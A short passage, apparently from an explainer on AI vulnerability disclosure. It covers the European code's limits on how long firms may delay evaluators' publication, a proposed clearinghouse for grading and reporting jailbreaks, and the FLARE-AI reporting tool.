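The European code also limits how long a company can block independent evaluators from publishing their findings, normally to 30 business days after the company learns of them. The company can block publication for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would substantially increase the risk. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and avoid misusing their access. The rule may not help a bounty hunter who has signed a separate agreement.

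Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks by a public standard, alert every affected company and government at once, and allow publication after a limited delay. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model and how long the fixes took. The idea comes from CERT/CC, a US center that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool's success depends on whether AI companies choose to respond.
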